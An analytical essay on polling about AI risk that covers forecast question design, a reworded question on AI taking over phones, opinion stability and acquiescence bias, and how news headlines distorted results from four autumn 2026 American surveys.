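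Under the same assumptions about the panel, we can also work back from a predicted vote share to a belief. Someone who predicted a vote share of 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, because (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70 is 0.043. So the 23% that the institute reported could come from people who thought rapid progress was much less likely than that.

Even this assumes that respondents reported an average. titotal points out that the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 36%, but if the penalty is just the size of the error, it is 20%, the share in the more likely of the two futures.

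Few respondents can have worked this out during the survey, and many probably just gave their probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he did this. The published averages therefore mix answers to different questions, and correcting the report's wording can't separate them because nobody knows how many others answered as he did.

The institute asked about votes because it wants to check how accurate its forecasters are. It can count votes in 2030 even if people disagree about how fast progress has been. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking about the panel is useful when a respondent has a fixed opinion. For example, someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say.

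titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. A prediction of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random. titotal's solution is to ask directly how likely each scenario is, then to add questions about the panel that the institute can score.

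By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report. The new version says the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also changed *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the results, although an automatically generated summary below it kept the old "23% chance". Karger said the mistake didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but considered this the question readers most wanted answered.

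### The rapid scenario beside a definition of AGI

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI using a much more exact definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results, so readers can compare a vivid question with a more precise one.

| | Rapid scenario | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents read | Prize-winning novels, new cancer cures, robots that fix plumbing | A commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at 90% or more of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
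| What settles it | How many panelists choose it as the best match | Whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists |
| Deadline | End of 2030 | Before 2100, with a forecast of the year |
| Experts' forecast | 23% of panelists, on average (2025) | 80% chance; if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050 (2026) |

Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The figure is rough because it combines two medians, but it suggests that experts considered votes for the rapid scenario in 2030 about as likely as AGI by 2039.

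Differences between the respondents probably don't explain the gap, since both forecasts come from the same panel, though not everyone answered both times. The time between the surveys should have narrowed the gap, because experts' expectations of AI's impact rose over that period. But the two questions describe different events. A system that did very well in most occupations but very badly in one would not meet the AGI definition, while the rapid scenario only has to match the world more closely than the moderate one does. Some panelists may choose it in a world that fits neither. The confusion over vote shares could also explain some of the gap. The scene itself may have raised the forecast, but to show that, the institute would have to split the panel at random and describe the same event one way to each half.

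### Public, experts and superforecasters

In the same 2026 survey, the institute asked about a test by METR, a research organisation that measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete. METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people on it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

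| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which success on 8-hour tasks has a 50% chance | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The first two rows are medians. The groups nearly agreed about 2026, but they differed by up to nine years about a goal less than three times as far away.

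The medians also imply very different rates of progress. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so if the public expects this to happen between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2037, each doubling takes more than seven years. The equivalent figure is nearly three years for experts and about 15 months for superforecasters. Yet to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon had to double in little more than eight months, so the public's answers imply a sharp, sudden slowdown. Progress could slow that much, but it seems more likely that people found it easier to adjust a recent figure than to name a distant year. Asking for the time horizon at the end of 2030, instead of the year when it reaches 8 hours, would test this directly.

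The METR result was part of a wider pattern. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first three rounds of LEAP, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest.

The public's forecast for 2026 was already too low before the survey closed on 11 May. Three days earlier, METR had published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Experts have also been too cautious. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a difficult programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after that round ended. Precise questions make such errors easier to detect, but a precise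 forecast can still be badly wrong.

### Alarm and slow forecasts

Americans sound alarmed about AI in polls with dramatic wording, while the institute's public panel expects slower progress than experts do. These findings may both be true, because a person who expects slow progress can still think the results will be terrible. The public panel was gloomier than the experts about AI's impact on the country, and 39% expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions. People can also fear losing their privacy or their job to software that exists today.

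Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who expect human-level AI to arrive late don't necessarily expect low test scores, because they may think the tests are poor measures of the abilities that matter. Similarly, a member of the public can have a view about whether AI will harm people without having one about software tasks.

The two kinds of survey also involve different people. The public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in the institute's previous studies, and its median member spent 29 minutes on each of the first surveys, for $8. Murphy and colleagues weighted the panel to match the US population by age, party and several other characteristics, but weighting doesn't make its members as casual as the average poll respondent. Answering so many questions about AI may have made them more sober about it, or they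 may always have been. The institute could find out by asking them YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

Carelessness is a less convincing explanation. Murphy and colleagues removed 35 members of the public who had rushed and given very short reasons. They also found that people's forecasts correlated only weakly with their accuracy in earlier studies (between −0.2 and 0.27). On self-driving trips, electricity use and drug discovery, the less accurate people tended to expect faster progress, so removing them would have made the public's forecasts even slower. But this check covers only the first three rounds, and the METR question may have been harder to understand.

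Finally, dramatic wording may raise the public's estimates. The rapid scenario is one of the few cases in which the public expected faster progress than experts. The public's average prediction was 26%, compared with 23% for experts and 14% for superforecasters. But the public gave lower estimates than experts on another broad, colourful question. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past inventions, on a scale from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. On average, the public gave a 22% chance that AI will match or exceed the Industrial Revolution, and experts gave 32%. The institute doesn't plan to settle that question, because the answer is a matter of opinion.

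The difference between speed and harm therefore explains most of the apparent contradiction, and the date may have been as late as 2037 because naming a distant year is awkward. That date doesn't show that the public's alarm is insincere. A pollster can't infer from a forecast about software tasks that a takeover is likely or unlikely.

### Rewriting the question about phones

Nobody could settle the question "Will AI take over people's phones by 2030?" One way to improve it is to model it on the institute's questions.

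The pollster first has to choose among the five meanings of a device takeover. To ask about machines that escape human control, the pollster could write "Will AI systems, acting against the instructions of the people responsible for them, take over people's phones by 2030?" This wording excludes unwanted updates and ordinary crime, which are probably more likely, and it no longer covers Carol's worry about her banking app.

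"By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Changing it to "between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030" removes the ambiguity and tells the pollster when to check the outcome. But with any deadline in that range, someone who is sure that a takeover will happen in 2040 has to give a low number and will look unworried.

The words "take over" are the hardest part of the question. In the strict sense a takeover is permanent, and no one can observe permanence by a deadline, because engineers might recover in January the phones they couldn't open in December. The pollster could instead ask whether owners will be unable to unlock, switch off or reset their phones for 30 days in a row, which a technician can check. But that question no longer covers irreversible loss of control, which is Ella's main fear. It also misses an AI that leaves the phone working normally while it reads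 the owner's messages and influences what she does.

Setting a minimum of one million phones in the United States prevents a single odd incident from settling the question, but it also makes the question about a national disaster rather than the respondent's own phone.

The pollster also needs to name a source that will settle whether the event happened, such as a public report by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government body that deals with threats to computer systems. People then have to forecast the agency's behaviour as well as the event. Someone who gives the lockout a 2% chance, but thinks the agency would confirm only half of such cases, should answer 1%. If a takeover also disabled the agency, another source would have to settle the question.

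With rules for unclear cases, the question could read:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, will AI systems, acting against the instructions of the people responsible for them, prevent the owners of at least one million phones in the United States from unlocking, switching off or resetting them for 30 days in a row? The answer is yes if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirms this in a public report by 30 June 2031. If the agency publishes no finding by then, five phone-security experts with no stake in the forecasts decide by majority vote. If criminals released the AI, the event counts only if the criminals could no longer stop it. A faulty update doesn't count, even if AI wrote the code. If the experts can't establish the cause, the answer is no.

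The rules make disputes less likely, but the text is now far too long for an ordinary poll. The pollster should test it by describing several imaginary incidents to a small group and asking whether each one counts. If people disagree about an incident, the wording needs more work.

A single question about a rare event can be settled without showing much about who judged the risk well. Murphy and colleagues score probabilities with the Brier score, the square of the error, so lower is better. If the lockout never happens, someone who said 8% scores 0.0064 and someone who said 1 in 5,000 scores 0.00000004. Both scores are close to perfect, while an answer of 50% would score 0.25.

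The pollster could learn more by adding questions about smaller lockouts, such as 1,000 phones for a day and 100,000 phones for a week. These are more likely to happen, so they give forecasters more chances to be wrong. But someone who is good at predicting small lockouts may not be good at predicting a national one.

### Keeping the scene as well

A government that wants to understand public anxiety would learn little from the phone question in its final form, because hardly anyone worries about a 30-day lockout that a government agency confirms by the following June. People worry about losing control of their lives. A list of conditions mostly can't express that worry, but a scenario can, and it also lets a pollster ask about many changes together. Murphy defended scenarios partly because a short set of them can cover more of the future than a question about one statistic, although he noted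 that some people at the institute found them much less convincing than the other questions.

The answer to a vivid question can't show whether people are right. A precise question makes forecasters commit to an answer that can be checked. The public's forecast of 3 hours, for example, proved too low within weeks. A poll finding that people are worried about AI can't be tested in this way.

A pollster with room for both could ask a random half of the sample about the scene and the other half the precise question. Everyone would then read the precise version and answer one more question: "If this happened, would you say that AI had taken over people's phones?" If most people say no, the precise question can be settled, but it describes an event that few of them had in mind. If most say yes, the forecasts are at least about something they would recognise as a takeover, though the pollster should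 still ask separately about a permanent takeover.

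## Checking whether people hold the expectation they report

A respondent can agree that a locked phone would count as an AI takeover without ever having wondered whether a takeover will happen. Most people who hadn't considered the question before the pollster asked will answer it anyway, and pollsters then count them alongside people who have expected a takeover for years.

To test whether people hold the expectation they report, researchers can check whether they mention the subject unprompted, how high they rank it against other issues, whether their answers to related questions are consistent, whether they give the same answer months later, and whether they act on the expectation. A sincere person can fail most of these checks, so it matters which one a critic relies on.

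### Opinions made up on the spot

The American political scientist Philip Converse made this problem famous in the 1960s, calling answers from people who have no real opinion "non-attitudes". His evidence came from a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

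Suppose that everyone with an opinion keeps it, while everyone else guesses each time and so matches their earlier answer half the time. If *g* is the share who guess, then

$$1 - \frac{g}{2} = \frac{13}{20}$$

which makes *g* 70%. Converse tried out a model of this kind. The 70% is almost certainly too high for a typical question, because some people do change their minds, and others have a real opinion but misread a vague question. But he had one good reason to suspect guessing. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, and if people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more changes.

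The answers were more stable on jobs and school desegregation than on foreign policy, and least stable on whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity. An AI takeover is further from most people's daily lives than any of these, which is a reason to expect unstable answers about it.

Later researchers described answers that fall between a firm belief and a random guess. Zaller (2012), looking back on his own book about public opinion, lists "top-of-the-head attitudes" among its key ideas. On this view, people answer from whatever comes to mind at that moment. Someone who has just read about an AI agent deleting a company's files may call a takeover likely, then call it unlikely a few days later after seeing a chatbot get a simple sum wrong. Kinder (2006) argues in *Belief systems today* that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes that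 people hold with conviction.

### The same people, four months later

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So people's expectations were about as stable as their reports of their own AI use, which they presumably don't make up.

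That is better than Converse might have predicted. But the 0.64 covers only 1,089 people, probably because it leaves out anyone who was unsure in either interview, and those people are the most likely to have no opinion. Also, Annenberg asked about impact in general, not about extinction or a takeover.

The least stable answers (a correlation of 0.55) were about new data centers in the respondent's own area, an issue that affects people more directly than most AI policy. Opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, so some people were clearly changing their minds. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that people were guessing.

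A steady total doesn't prove that individual people's views are steady. The share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in June 2025, but these could be largely different people. If a thousand people toss a coin today and again in two years, there will be about 500 heads each time, but only about 250 people will get heads twice.

### The habit of agreeing

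Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content (acquiescence bias). In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) gave random groups opposite versions of the same statements and found that this bias could raise the estimated share of people who hold some conspiracy beliefs by 50% or more.

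Part of this may come from people who don't answer seriously. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a re-examination of that work, concludes that inattentive and fraudulent respondents produced one relationship in the original results, and that attention checks alone don't fully solve the problem. YouGov (2025) included a zombie apocalypse in its August list of likely causes of human extinction, which serves as a rough check. It was picked by 3% of people overall, 6% of adults under 30 and 0% of those over 65. Some of the young people were presumably joking, but 21% of adults under 30 picked robots or AI, so jokes can't account for most of those answers.

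Pollsters can measure the habit of agreeing with two opposite statements. One random half of the sample says whether "AI will take control of society away from people" is true, and the other half does the same for "People will keep control of society, however advanced AI becomes". Say a share *a* agrees with anything, and a share *t* of the rest expects a takeover. The shares who agree with the two statements are then

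$$Y_1 = a + (1-a)t \qquad Y_2 = a + (1-a)(1-t)$$

and they add up to 1 + *a*. If 50% agree with the first statement and 70% with the second, the total is 120%, so *a* is 20%. Among everyone else, the share who expect a takeover is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%, noticeably lower than the 50% that a poll with only the first statement would report.

Two polls happen to come close to this design. In 2023, 67% of US adults told Rethink Priorities (2023) that it was at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In October 2025, 61% told Yahoo/YouGov (2025) that it was likely that AI would *never* surpass human intelligence. AI improved a great deal between the polls, so it would be odd if people had really become more doubtful that it would surpass them. The two figures add up to 128%, but this doesn't show that 28% of Americans agree with whatever statement they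 are given, because the polls used different samples and different answer scales. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance can also honestly call it "moderately likely".

Embarrassment can instead lead people to hide a belief that could make them look unhinged. Rethink Priorities looked for this by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. A few people may have been hiding the belief, or the guesses may have been inaccurate because people aren't used to guessing such numbers. Rethink Priorities doesn't claim to know which explanation is right.

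### Can AI destroy humanity without surpassing it?

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| It will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| It will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
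| It will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| It will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| It will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

More than half of the respondents thought each prediction likely, whether it was hopeful, frightening or dismissive. For example, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 61% said it was likely never to surpass human intelligence. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have said both, give or take a percentage point for rounding. The overlap could be as high as 53%.

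This isn't necessarily a contradiction. A virus can kill people without being clever, and AI in a weapons system might do the same. The prediction about intelligence contains two claims, and some people may have called it likely because they were sure of the first, that AI will keep improving. Others may use "somewhat likely" for anything that could well happen, and it is consistent to give a 40% chance to each of two outcomes that exclude each other. If we count only people who said "very likely", the shares are 20% and 22%, so possibly nobody gave that answer to both predictions.

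By the same arithmetic, at least 24% thought both that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control and that it will never surpass human intelligence. That combination is harder to explain, though an AI could escape human control without being more intelligent than humans.

In the question immediately before these predictions, 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, six points fewer than the share who thought AI was likely to destroy it. So at least about 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity without expecting its effect to be mostly negative. They may have been among the 13% who were not sure about the effect.

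The published table has no "not sure" column for the five predictions, and the likely and unlikely shares add up to 100%. If people could not say they were unsure, those 13% had to choose "likely" or "unlikely". Pollsters often omit this option. *Measurement Gap* cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% explicitly offered "don't know" or "not sure", although those polls tested political knowledge. Adding the option to the Yahoo/YouGov question would probably lower the 53%, and it would be useful to know by how much.

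### Expecting extinction and ranking other things higher

The ranking check gives the strongest result. *The Argument*'s "25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care" (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI likely, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up about nine in ten of those who expected extinction (25/27, or 93%).

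This is weaker evidence than it seems that they didn't mean it. Only 6% of voters ranked AI that high, so even if all of them expected extinction, the proportion could not have been lower than 21 ÷ 27, or 78%.

Most voters who ranked AI as a top issue did not think extinction likely. In the poll, 27% of voters expected extinction and 25% did so without ranking AI, so only about 2% did both. About 4%, twice as many, ranked AI but did not think extinction likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, schools or data centers, since people mean different things by "AI". If the two answers were unrelated, about 1.6% of voters (6% of 27%) would have given both by coincidence, which is close to the 2% in the poll. Rounding could change that 2% to 1% or 3%, so there may be a weak link, but the ranking seems to measure mostly something other than fear of extinction.

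Rankings of the *causes* of extinction are a fairer comparison, since everything on the list would kill everyone. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, where people could pick up to three causes, robots and AI (16%) came fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%), and barely ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%). In the Rethink Priorities poll of 2023, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. People could pick only one cause in that poll, so the rise from 4% to 16% doesn't show that fear of AI has grown.

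The other options on the list also affect how many people pick AI. Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats did (18% and 12%), but 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats may have had fewer picks left for AI.

Asking people only for the most likely cause of extinction can miss many who think AI is a likely one. Rethink Priorities also asked the same people how likely extinction from AI was, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years. At least 18% of the sample held that view but named something else as the most likely cause, or named no cause.

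### Why a sincere belief may change so little

The headline on The Argument's article goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". When voters can name only two top issues, one who ranks AI third, after prices and health care, counts the same as one who has never thought about it. People also tend to rank issues by what affects them today, so they may leave out something they expect to happen later, just as hardly anyone would name death as a top issue even though everybody expects to die.

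Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's political polling, thinks the danger "stays theoretical" as long as voters don't see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls found that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. His own poll partly supports the idea. For most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they didn't oppose one for software engineering and manufacturing, which he considers the most exposed to AI. The Annenberg interviews also fit, since opposition to local data centers jumped while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly moved. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity, but only 32% expected one on their own lives.

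Behaviour is an even weaker check than ranking, because it is unclear what someone who sincerely expects a takeover should do differently. She can't buy insurance against human extinction, and AI companies won't notice if she stops using chatbots. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and suggested that people may dwell more on problems such as job loss because they feel able to do something about them. Someone who expects a disaster she can't prevent can still reasonably keep going to work.

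People can, however, say what they want the government to do, and their answers are more consistent. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause on some AI research and 25% against, using more neutral wording than YouGov, which had found around 60% in favour. Rethink Priorities also found 70% support for regulating AI through an agency like the one that approves medicines. Monmouth University had found 55% support with a nearly identical question a few months earlier, and Harris and MITRE had found 82% with a broader one. The level of support depends on the wording and the sample, but a majority was in favour every time, and support for safeguards was still high in autumn 2026.

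People's tendency to agree with statements can't explain all of this. Annenberg gave people no statement to agree with, but asked them to choose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" of regulation. In spring, 65% had already chosen "too little", close to the 68% in summer. In a YouGov poll taken during the same days as The Argument's, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 1% said too slowly (*More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively*, 2026).

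This shows that people have real opinions about AI, but not that they expect extinction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online. Either belief is reason enough to want more regulation.

Links between people's answers are more relevant to whether they hold the expectation they report. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more worried about AI and more likely to support a pause, though the link with regulation was not robust. Random answers would not produce such links. A habit of agreeing might, because *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* found in 160 tests that agree/disagree questions can severely distort the relationships between answers and even reverse them. But people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose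 the pause, which a habit of agreeing doesn't explain.

### Asking again, with the statement reversed

The critics' reading is that many people made up their answer on the spot. The other reading is that they do expect extinction but have more urgent things to think about. The checks differ in how well they can separate the two:

| Check | If people made the answer up | If they believe it but other things press more |
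|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mention | Rare | Rare |
| Rank among political issues | Low | Low |
| Behaviour | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
| Fit with related answers | Poor, unless they agree with everything | Fairly good |
| Same view months later, with the statement reversed | Little better than chance | Usual |

The result in The Argument's headline would be expected whether voters had a settled belief or answered at random, so it can't show which is true. The best test is to interview the same people again. Of 1,000 voters like those in its poll, 270 would call extinction from AI likely in the first interview. If every voter answered at random, with a 27% chance of saying "likely" each time, only about 73 of those 270 would say it again, compared with nearly all of them if every voter had a settled belief.

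Someone who agrees with every statement would give the same answer in both interviews, so the second interview should give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as "Humanity will survive the development of AI". A person who says both statements are likely to be true probably has no firm view on either. A third interview, a year or so later, would help separate guessing from real changes of mind, as it did for Converse.

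The pollster should also ask how certain people are. *Measuring Misperceptions* points out that people who endorse a falsehood often only find it more plausible than not, because of other things they believe. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless might likewise lean towards calling a takeover "likely". The study tried an exercise in which respondents read four descriptions of someone answering a question about the price of gas, guessed how certain that person was, and then learned which level of certainty fitted best. It took 60 to 90 seconds and made the measured misperceptions about 40% more stable over time. The exercise doesn't require anyone to know the truth about AI, so it might well help measure expectations of a takeover.

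The first interview may get people thinking about AI, and some will form an opinion they didn't have before. To allow for this, the pollster should ask a fresh sample the same questions at the time of the second interview and compare the two groups.

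## Reading a published poll: four American surveys of autumn 2026

Someone who reads about a poll in the news has only what the pollster and the press published, but that is often enough to work out what the headline figure means.

Four polls of Americans appeared within about a month in the autumn of 2026. Public First, a London research firm, ran one for the news site Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the main results. CBS News ran another with YouGov, and Quinnipiac University Poll ran a third. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, ran the fourth, which the Associated Press described in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

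| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample and mode | Subject of the question | Answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant, moderate, very small or none | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, online | AI models acting on their own to harm people, and people using them to do harm | Separate answers for each harm | "Most" worry about the first, and even more about the second |
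| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, probably by phone | Whether future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very, somewhat, not so or not at all concerned | 73% concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Adults from NORC's own panel | The pace of AI development | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64% say too fast |

News stories usually shorten the questions, so anyone who wants to reuse one should copy it from the pollster's full questionnaire. The full documents also contain details that news stories rarely report. For a poll from the previous year, AP-NORC (2025) noted that half the sample got the answer options in reverse order, and listed how many people skipped the question. Quinnipiac University (2026) shows that in March its interviewers described AI as technology that lets computers do human tasks, including "making decisions", which may have made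 a threat from AI easier to imagine. CBS News (2026) includes a question from May that 71% answered yes and 29% no, with no column for people who were unsure. If the September questions had the same format, people without a view had to pick a side or skip.

The published margins of error aren't comparable either. Politico's margin is 2.2 points and CBS's is 2.5, although their samples are almost the same size. Without an adjustment for weighting, both would be 2.2. Politico's figure therefore seems to leave out the precision lost through weighting, while CBS's includes a design effect of about 1.3. *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, published by the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, gives Quinnipiac's margin as 3.5 points. The unadjusted figure would be 2.8, so that margin probably accounts for weighting too.

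### Where to cut the scale

In the Politico poll, 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That leaves 15%, who presumably didn't know. An editor could take any of these figures from the same interviews:

| Americans who ... | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
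| call the risk almost certain | 17 | 17% |
| see at least a significant risk | 17 + 20 | 37% |
| see at least a moderate risk | 17 + 20 + 26 | 63% |
| see at least a moderate risk, among those with a view | 63 ÷ 85 | 74% |
| see a moderate risk *at most* | 26 + 22 | 48% |

The people who answered "moderate" count towards both the 63% and the 48%, so the public can look worried or relaxed depending on which figure is quoted. Like other words for likelihood, "moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 40% to another. The options also don't form a consistent scale, because "almost certain" describes a probability while "significant" could describe a small probability of something terrible.

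The cut point also affects comparisons between groups. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by vote in the 2024 presidential election:

| Cut point | Harris voters | Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% | 0 points |
| At least significant | 43% | 34% | 9 points |
| At least moderate | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

A journalist could use the first row to report that both sides share the same fear, or the last row to report a partisan divide. The last row comes from The Express Tribune. Adding The Blaze's three categories gives slightly different totals, 72% for Harris voters and 61% for Trump voters. Rounding easily explains the one-point difference but could only just explain the two-point one, so one of the published figures may be wrong.

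Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. A journalist could report just as accurately that 60% of Americans were less than very concerned, which would leave readers with a different impression of the same answers.

The best figures to cite depend on the claim. The 63% and the 73% are fair evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the danger. The 17% and the 38% are better for a claim that Americans are alarmed, because a person who is somewhat concerned may hardly think about the danger from one month to the next. Only the 17% might be the share of Americans who expect AI to destroy humanity, and that depends on how respondents understood the answer.

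### People using AI, or AI acting on its own

Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

A forced choice like this shows which of two worries is greater for each respondent, but not how strong either one is. If everybody rated their worry about misuse at 8 out of 10 and their worry about autonomous agents at 7, all of them would choose misuse, and the result would be 100% to 0%. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The result shows that many more Americans put misuse first, but each of them may be only slightly more worried about it than about autonomous agents.

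CBS News asked about the two harms separately, and most people worried about each, with misuse again ahead. Quinnipiac made people choose between them, so its 33% for AI acting on its own leaves out people who worry about that but worry more about misuse. The CBS questions can't show how many people would put autonomous AI first.

The forced choice also helps in interpreting the 73% who were concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac's survival question apparently didn't exclude threats from a government or a terrorist using a future AI system. Since 73% were concerned about survival and 52% put misuse first, at least 25% of Americans must have done both. By the same arithmetic, between 6% and 33% were concerned about survival and put autonomous agents first. That group is the closest in this poll to people who worry about an AI takeover, and even 33% is less than half of 73%. Quinnipiac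 could narrow the range by publishing how the answers to the two questions overlapped.

### From "somewhat concerned" to "fear"

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) and Sabah's *ABD’liler yapay zekadan endişeli*, a report in a Turkish newspaper, both cover the Quinnipiac result. Their headlines show how its meaning changed on the way to the reader:

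| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | |
| Headline of Quinnipiac's release | 73% concerned about a "potential threat to human survival" | Two levels of concern became one, and the word "future" disappeared |
| International Business Times | Almost three in four "fear" that AI could threaten human survival | People who were somewhat concerned became afraid |
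| Sabah | 73% see AI as a threat (in Turkish) | Concern about a possibility became a belief about AI as it is now, and survival disappeared |

No single step is outrageous, and Sabah gives the separate percentages correctly below its headline. But a reader who sees only the headline will think 73% of Americans believe something Quinnipiac didn't ask them about.

Politico's result changed in a similar way. Common Dreams quotes Politico's own summary, that 63% of Americans say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, this understates the result, because people who saw a *very small* risk also think AI could destroy humanity and should be counted. Readers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and take "could" to mean fairly likely. Landymore's headline described the same 63% as a majority who are "terrified", though the question was about the size of a risk.

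The word "could" makes a statement easy to accept. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. In July 2023, three in four Democrats and Republicans alike already believed that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race. So a poll finding that about 75% of people see AI as a possible threat isn't remarkable in itself.

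Reporters also disagree about what the 17% believe. The Blaze reports that they think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, while Landymore describes them as almost certain that AI *could* do so, which is compatible with thinking it unlikely. Only the exact question and answer options can show which description is closer. If those are ambiguous too, respondents probably also interpreted them differently.

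CBS also changed its own findings. Its article describes people who worry that AI models will harm people, but a CBS News video is titled "Most Americans think AI will harm humans", which turns a worry into an expectation. The summary of another video, *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*, refers to "other countries" using AI to harm humans, while the article refers to people in general doing so. Unless CBS asked separately about other countries, the summary describes a narrower event that leaves out ordinary criminals in the United States.

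Some headlines describe a poll's results fairly. The full headline of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 8 in 10 want AI "kept under human control". AP-NORC had asked how important it was for the US government to ensure this, and about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important. The headline leaves out the government, but those respondents would probably agree that it describes their view.

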